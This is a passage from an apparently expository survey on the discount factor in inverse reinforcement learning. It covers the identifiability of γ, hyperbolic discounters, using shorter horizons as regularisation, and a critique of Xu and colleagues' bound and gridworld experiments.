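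*Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) studies restrictions that apply directly to utility, for example that an action has the same immediate utility in two states. Each restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation has finitely many solutions, but possibly more than one.

Choices in two states may not be enough to identify the discount factor. For example, a person is offered a job that requires effort now and pays 1 later. The payment arrives after one step in the first state and after two in the second. If the effort is equally unpleasant in both states and the payment has a known weight of 1, the log-odds of accepting the job differ by γ − γ². A difference of 0.09 fits both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, because the difference is small both for a very patient person, who barely minds the extra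 delay, and for a very impatient one, who cares little about either payment. Adding a third state, where the payment arrives after three steps, distinguishes the two values, since the log-odds in the second and third states differ by 0.081 for γ = 0.9 and by 0.009 for γ = 0.1.

Linear rewards with a small set of features rely on the same kind of assumption. If effort has a single weight, a step of effort must be equally unpleasant in every state. This is why the three choice frequencies in the earlier example could determine γ. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate of γ will be wrong too. Suppose people find the effort worse by 0.05 when the payment is further away. The difference in log-odds then rises from 0.09 to 0.14, and the higher of the two solutions for γ falls from 0.9 to 0.83, so the researcher would mistake the extra dislike of effort for impatience.

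### People who do not discount exponentially

Every demonstrator so far has had some true γ, but a person who discounts hyperbolically has none. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit one step later 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the task. The person weights a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1 + t).

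Before the person buys, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After the person buys, exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is better. The person's preference reverses although the rewards have not changed and nothing unexpected has happened. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

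With other kinds, the reward alone doesn't determine what the person will do. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types:

- A resolute person follows the plan that looked best at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise.
- A naïve person makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change it later, so they buy the membership and then go home.
- A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and goes home without buying.

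A learner that knows the rewards but assumes exponential discounting would infer that γ is above about 0.59 for the resolute person and below it for the sophisticated person. It could not explain the naïve person's behaviour with any γ, because buying a membership and then leaving is always worth −1. If it also had to infer the rewards, it could explain this behaviour only by concluding that the person does not mind paying for a membership they never use.

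The type of data matters too. Even a naïve person prefers the plan with exercise when comparing the two in advance, but goes home when demonstrating. An algorithm that combines comparisons and demonstrations under a single γ would have to treat one of them as a mistake.

Skalse and Abate define noisy versions of the three types, similar to Boltzmann rationality. The behaviour of the noisy naïve and sophisticated types determines the reward up to a generalised form of potential shaping, which subtracts the same amount from the values of all actions in a state. Unlike ordinary shaping, this form has no simple formula, but in a task that ends, one can compute it by working backwards from the last step. There is still no exact result for the resolute type, because its choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

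The results cover only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights do not have a finite sum, so the total reward in an endless task could be infinite.

Even if a learner knows the demonstrator's type and discount function exactly, the reward it learns may not be safe to use with a different discount function. Skalse and Abate compare the weight that each discount function gives to the next step relative to the present. If these weights differ, then in any task where the agent can influence which state comes next, every true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour in the demonstrator but different behaviour under the new discount function.

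Hyperbolic discounting with weights of 1/(1 + t) gives the next step a weight of 0.5, so the problem arises for a designer who plans with any exponential discount factor other than 0.5. At γ = 0.5, the first two weights agree, but the third is 1/3 under hyperbolic discounting and 1/4 under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that some environments still cause the problem at γ = 0.5.

This is a serious limitation for a designer who wants to help people follow through on their long-term plans. The designer might observe a naïve person and then train an assistant with exponential discounting, so that its advice stays consistent over time. But even unlimited observations may not determine which advice is best. As before, a small set of features could rule out many of the alternative rewards. Several researchers have built algorithms for people who discount hyperbolically, but Skalse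 and Abate leave open which of the three types describes people best, and what happens when a learner assumes the wrong discount function.

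## Using a shorter horizon on purpose when demonstrations are few

When demonstrations are scarce, a learner can get closer to the expert's policy by assuming a discount factor below the true one. The reason is easier to see in ordinary planning, where the agent knows the reward and estimates only the transition probabilities.

### Planning with an estimated model

Suppose the machine in the running example works with probability q and otherwise never produces anything. With free effort and a true γ of 0.99, investing is worth 95.1q and staying is worth 50, so investing is better if q is above 0.526. An agent that plans at γ = 0.9 invests only if its estimate of q is above 0.847.

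The agent estimates q from three earlier machines. If the true q is 0.4, staying is right. At γ = 0.99, the agent wrongly invests if two or three of the machines worked, which happens 35% of the time. At γ = 0.9, it makes this mistake only if all three worked, which happens 6% of the time.

The lower γ helps here because it biases the agent towards staying. But if q is 0.8, investing is the right choice, and the agent invests 90% of the time at γ = 0.99 but only 51% at γ = 0.9. More data would make the bias worse. After a thousand machines, the agent's estimate of q would be close to 0.8, and an agent planning at γ = 0.9 would almost never invest.

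Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain that a shorter horizon helps because it reduces overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a small sample. For a fixed reward function without ties, only one policy can be optimal at γ = 0, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ approaches 1, nearly every policy is optimal for some transition probabilities, so a poor model can lead the planner to more wrong policies.

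They prove that this set of policies never shrinks as γ grows. If a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9 in one environment, it is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a slower version of that environment, where the agent stays put with probability 0.909 at each step. Each move then takes 11 steps on average, which exactly offsets the higher discount factor.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions and evaluated every policy at γ = 0.99. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 random trajectories of ten steps each. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 trajectories. When they used tree search with an accurate simulator, the best search depth also increased with the number of simulated trajectories.

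### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation is any deliberate restriction or penalty that makes a learner less sensitive to noise in its data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that lowering γ in temporal-difference learning is exactly equivalent to keeping the true γ and adding a penalty on squared value estimates, once the rewards and step size are rescaled. The penalty's weight is (γ_true − γ)/(2γ), which is 0.05 when γ is lowered from 0.99 to 0.9.

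On random 4-by-4 grids, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helped most when there was little data, when the data covered the states evenly, and when trajectories took a long time to spread over the grid. A standard penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well in these small problems, so discounting is one of several ways to get this benefit.

Planning with a learned model has a similar equivalence. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, show that a lower γ gives the same optimal policy as mixing the estimated transition probabilities with a distribution over next states that is the same for every state and action. If this distribution has share ε, the discounted value of the next state becomes

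γ(1 − ε)E[V(s')] + γεk,

where k is the same number for every state and action. In a task that never ends, this constant doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so what remains is ordinary planning with discount factor γ(1 − ε). *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the share as ε = (γ − γ_low)/γ, which is about 9% for a reduction from 0.99 to 0.9.

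The share is the same however much the agent knows about an action. A 9% share is equivalent to 100 imaginary observations for an action the agent has tried 1,000 times, but only one for an action it has tried ten times. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) call this an unintended consequence, because the regularisation is strongest where the agent has the most data. The penalty in temporal-difference learning has the same defect, since a state that never appears in the data gets no penalty.

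### A bound for inverse reinforcement learning

In IRL the learner uses γ twice, first to infer a reward from the demonstrations and then to plan with that reward. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) analyses what happens when both steps use an assumed γ below the expert's γ*. In this analysis, the expert is deterministic and optimal for a reward between 0 and R_max, and the learner sees N state-action pairs.

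They measure the learner's loss under the true reward and the true γ*, as the largest amount by which its policy falls short of the expert's from any state. According to their theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ this loss is at most

[2R_max/(1 − γ)²] √(log(|S||Π_γ|/δ)/(2N)) + [(γ* − γ)/((1 − γ*)(1 − γ))] R_max.

Here |S| is the number of states and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The estimation term, which contains the square root, represents the error in the learned reward. It falls with more data and rises with γ. The horizon term represents the error from planning over too short a horizon and disappears when γ = γ*. The sum of the two terms can be lowest at an intermediate γ. Jiang and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for planning with a known reward.

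The horizon term simplifies to the difference between the two effective horizons:

[1/(1 − γ*) − 1/(1 − γ)] R_max.

For γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, this is (100 − 10) = 90 times the largest reward. The highest possible value is 100 times the largest reward, so even with unlimited data the bound would exclude only the worst tenth of possible losses.

With limited data, the bound excludes nothing. For a world with 100 states and nine actions, if all policies are possible and δ = 0.05, the bound at γ = 0.9 falls below 100 only after about 45,000 demonstrated pairs. If each pair came from a random state, seeing the expert's action in every state would take about 520 pairs on average. The bound suggests which way to adjust γ, but a designer cannot use it to calculate the best value.

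The actual loss from a short horizon depends on the task. In the running example with free effort, planning at γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 loses nothing, because investing is optimal at both. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies properties of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate.

The derivation of the estimation term has a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues estimate the expert's policy by recording the demonstrated action in each observed state and leaving other states blank. The error they bound counts only wrong recorded actions, so it ignores mistakes in unobserved states. Since a deterministic expert never demonstrates a wrong action, this error is zero however few demonstrations there are. The bound also differs between the main text and the appendix, shrinking as 1/√N in one and growing as √N in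 the other.

Moreover, the argument concerns the compatible reward closest to the true one. An algorithm may choose another, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen reward's error may differ from their bound. The theorem therefore gives a plausible reason to try a shorter horizon, but the main evidence for doing so comes from the experiments.

### Whether more policies become possible as γ grows

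Xu and colleagues attribute overfitting to the growth of Π_γ, which they define as the set of policies that are optimal at γ for at least one reward function with a unique best immediate action in every state. They claim that this set contains one policy at γ = 0 and never shrinks as γ increases.

The claim about γ = 0 is false under this definition. For any deterministic policy, we can define a reward of 1 for the actions it chooses and 0 for all others. Each state then has a unique best immediate action, and the policy is optimal at every γ because it earns the maximum reward at every step. The set therefore always contains all |A|^|S| deterministic policies, where |A| is the number of actions. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the reward fixed and varying only the transitions. They noted that if the reward could vary too, every policy could be optimal at every γ.

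Xu and colleagues' proof considers one reward function at a time. The claim becomes correct if the best immediate action in each state is the same for every reward in the class. In the running example, this could mean that staying always has a higher immediate reward than the first step of effort. Staying is then the only possible optimal policy at γ = 0, while investing can also be optimal at higher values. Without this restriction, a person who enjoys effort enough would invest even at γ = 0.

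Their proof that the set never shrinks also works with the restriction. To keep a policy optimal at a higher γ, they subtract the same amount from the reward of every action in a given state, so the best immediate action stays the same.

This restriction doesn't match how IRL is normally used, since a learner rarely knows in advance which action has the highest immediate reward. It doesn't match one of the algorithms they tested either. Their linear-programming method learns one reward per state, so all actions in a state have the same immediate reward. If such rewards can take any value, the set of possible optimal policies is the same at every γ above 0. For any value function V and a policy that always moves to the highest expected V, the reward

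R(s) = V(s) − γE[V(s')]

makes that policy optimal at the chosen γ.

The set may depend on γ again if the rewards are limited in size and the expert's action must beat the alternatives by a required margin. The errors at high γ may also come from how the linear-programming method treats states without demonstrations. When it infers the reward, it gives these states no successors, as if the process ended there. The future it omits can be worth up to 9 times the largest reward at γ = 0.9, and up to 99 times at γ = 0.99. If so, a shorter horizon helps much as it does in ordinary planning, by limiting the errors that an inaccurate model causes.

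### The gridworld and objectworld experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their idea on four kinds of grid, with ten randomly generated environments of each kind. The agent has nine actions, and its moves are random 10% of the time.

| Task | States | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 100 | 1 at four goals, 0 elsewhere |
| Gridworld-hard | 225 | 1 at six goals, 0 elsewhere |
| Objectworld-linear | 100 | 3 or 1 at an object, depending on its outer colour, 0 elsewhere |
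| Objectworld-nonlinear | 100 | 1 near objects of both colours, −1 at other places near the second colour, 0 elsewhere |

They adapted Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and maximum-entropy IRL. The latter has no discounting, so they varied the number of steps it looks ahead, up to a true horizon of 20. They measured error by counting the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert.

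With few demonstrations, the error fell as γ or the horizon increased, reached its minimum at a setting below the true one, and then rose sharply. With many demonstrations, the linear-programming method had a low error even at small γ, because it could reproduce the demonstrated actions step by step. Maximum-entropy IRL still needed an intermediate horizon, because its linear reward was too inflexible to copy every action. In all four tasks, the best setting was below the true one for both algorithms.

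The best γ was high when demonstrations were scarcest, fell with a moderate number, and then rose again as more were added. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations the error is large anyway, and a long horizon at least lets the learner generalise what it has seen to nearby states. They suggest that avoiding overfitting matters more with a moderate amount of data, and that overfitting is less of a risk when data is plentiful. This explanation is reasonable, but the bound doesn't predict the initial fall. Its estimation term only shrinks with more data, so the γ that minimises the bound should only rise.

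The tasks may also favour short horizons. In the two gridworlds, all goals are worth the same and the expert heads for the nearest one. Suppose a learner correctly finds a goal three steps away but also infers a false one 20 steps away with a reward 30% higher. If the agent can stay at whichever goal it reaches, the false goal is more attractive at γ = 0.99 (1.06 to 0.97), but the nearby goal is more attractive at γ = 0.9 (0.73 to 0.16). A preference for nearby rewards corrects the mistake here, but it would cause one in a task where the expert gives up a small immediate reward for a larger one later.

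In the maximum-entropy results, the shorter horizon may do better partly because its data are more varied. For each horizon, Xu and colleagues collected new demonstrations of that length and kept the total number of demonstrated states the same. With 100 states in total, a horizon of five steps gives 20 trajectories from random starting points, and a horizon of 20 gives five. They chose this design to avoid the bias that comes from cutting long trajectories into pieces, but a designer with a fixed set of recordings cannot collect new ones for every horizon.

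Shortening the horizon can also make an algorithm worse. *Offline Imitation Learning By Controlling The Effective Planning Horizon* studies imitation from recorded data alone. According to its abstract, shorter horizons magnified approximation errors in existing algorithms and significantly reduced their performance, so the algorithms needed a correction before they could benefit from a shorter horizon.

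### What a count of wrong actions leaves out

The bound is about long-run value, but in their experiments Xu and colleagues count wrong actions as a proxy for the loss in value. The two can be very different. In the running example with free effort and a true γ of 0.99, a learner that stays instead of investing is wrong in one state out of six but loses 47% of the achievable value. In a large grid, an agent could be wrong in many states it almost never visits and lose very little value.

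The count also treats all mistakes alike. Moving away from the only goal counts the same as taking a slightly longer route to it. If two actions are equally good, choosing the one the expert didn't choose still counts as an error.

A short horizon causes mistakes in decisions whose benefits arrive late, and a few of these decisions can determine most of the long-run value. A lower γ could therefore reduce the number of wrong actions while increasing the loss in value. Researchers could test this by running each learned policy and calculating its discounted return under the true reward and γ = 0.99, both of which they know in these simulated tasks.

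### Choosing γ by cross-validation

A designer has to choose a shorter horizon without knowing the true reward. Xu and colleagues do this by cross-validation. For each of 20 discount factors sampled between 0 and 0.99, they learn a reward from 80% of the demonstrated pairs and use it to plan a policy. They then select the discount factor whose policy makes the fewest mistakes on the other 20%.

The selected policies made fewer errors than policies learned with the true γ, and almost as few as those of an oracle, which trained on all the demonstrations and chose γ by checking the expert's action in every state. However, small validation sets make the choice of γ coarse. With 50 demonstrated pairs, only ten are available for validation, so the error count has 11 possible values and several of the 20 candidates will probably tie.

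Jiang and colleagues earlier used cross-validation for planning with an estimated model. They divided the data into three parts and scored each policy by its value in a model built from the part held back. No fixed γ was best for every amount of data, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed γ each time. They warned that these scores are biased, because a policy's value is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. A model built from a small validation set can look less random than the real environment, which may inflate a short-sighted policy's score. Scoring policies by counting wrong actions avoids this bias but ignores long-run value.

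A single γ may be a poor compromise for the whole task. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) points out that a few states can be enough to make the Blackwell discount factor very high. It suggests varying the discount factor by state, so that an agent looks far ahead only where it needs to.

The γ selected by cross-validation is not an estimate of how the expert weighs the future. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the expert's discount factor was always 0.99, while the selected value rose and fell with the number of demonstrations. To estimate how much weight a doctor gives the future, a designer needs a method built for that purpose, such as the one by Yao and colleagues.

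### A good policy from a wrong reward

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in γ can ruin the learned reward. This is compatible with the benefit of a lower γ because the two results use different measures of success. Xu and colleagues use the learned reward with the γ that produced it, in the environment of the demonstrations, and check only the resulting actions. Skalse and Abate judge the reward by how it ranks all policies, and they consider the worst reward that fits the data.

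With enough data, a learner can match the expert's actions at almost any assumed γ, because the learned reward can compensate for the error in γ. When demonstrations are few, the assumed γ affects how the learner predicts the expert's actions in states the demonstrations don't cover, and a lower γ may make those predictions more accurate. In either case, the learner can predict the expert's actions well and still have the wrong reward.

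For example, suppose an expert with γ* = 0.99 finds effort extremely unpleasant, with c = 20. The expert stays, because staying is worth 50 and investing is worth −2.9. A learner that assumes γ = 0.8 can explain this behaviour with a reward for output alone, because at that discount factor staying yields more output (2.5) than investing (1.64). The learner's policy matches the expert's in every state.

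Now suppose the designer finds out that the true discount factor is 0.99 and plans again with the same learned reward. On output alone, investing is worth 95.1 and staying is worth 50, so the agent invests. Correcting the discount factor therefore lowers the policy's value under the expert's real reward from 50 to −2.9.

A reward learned with a deliberately short horizon should be used only with the γ that produced it. If the designer later needs a longer horizon, it is safer to relearn the reward from the original demonstrations. The same caution applies if the environment changes.
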